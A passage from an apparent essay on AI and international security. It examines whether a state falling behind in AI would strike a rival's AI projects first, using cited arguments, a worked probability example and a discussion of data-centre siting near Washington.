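A laggard that expects to be disarmed might attack first. Pruet and colleagues explain that whether it does depends on how suddenly AI brings military power. If the benefits arrive gradually, the laggard loses by attacking and can tolerate the consequences of waiting, but waiting might seem worse than war if a small lead could quickly become decisive.

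Patell and Guest list three things the laggard might doubt: that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to gain one, and that it would use it to threaten the laggard's survival. Suppose the laggard would lose 100 units if it were disarmed and 20 if it attacked the leader's AI projects now, including the risk of nuclear war. Attacking makes sense only if the laggard puts the chance of being disarmed above 20 percent. If it gives each of the three claims a 50 percent chance, given that the ones before it are true, the overall chance is 12.5 percent, and it should wait. At 60 percent each, the overall chance is about 22 percent, and it should attack. A modest change in the laggard's beliefs could therefore start a war, and the leader might prevent one by casting doubt on just one of the claims.

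Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that a state would launch such a war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and it's hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear-armed state over activity that looks harmless. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis, and that a state might take that risk again if it saw a rival's AI improving explosively.

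Many American data centres are in northern Virginia, close to Washington. Pimpale says that even a limited conventional strike on them could look like a nuclear attack on the government, because warning systems can't detect whether an approaching missile carries a nuclear warhead. He suggests building important data centres in remote places to reduce this risk.

Any of this could happen even if the laggard is wrong about the threat. Rendall and colleagues note that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make a state quick to use its weapons in a crisis. Pruet and colleagues observe that a state is less likely to attack if it believes it has time to respond to a new technology. The leader therefore has some reason to welcome the laggard's covered roads and spare submarines, because a rival that trusts them is less likely to strike first.
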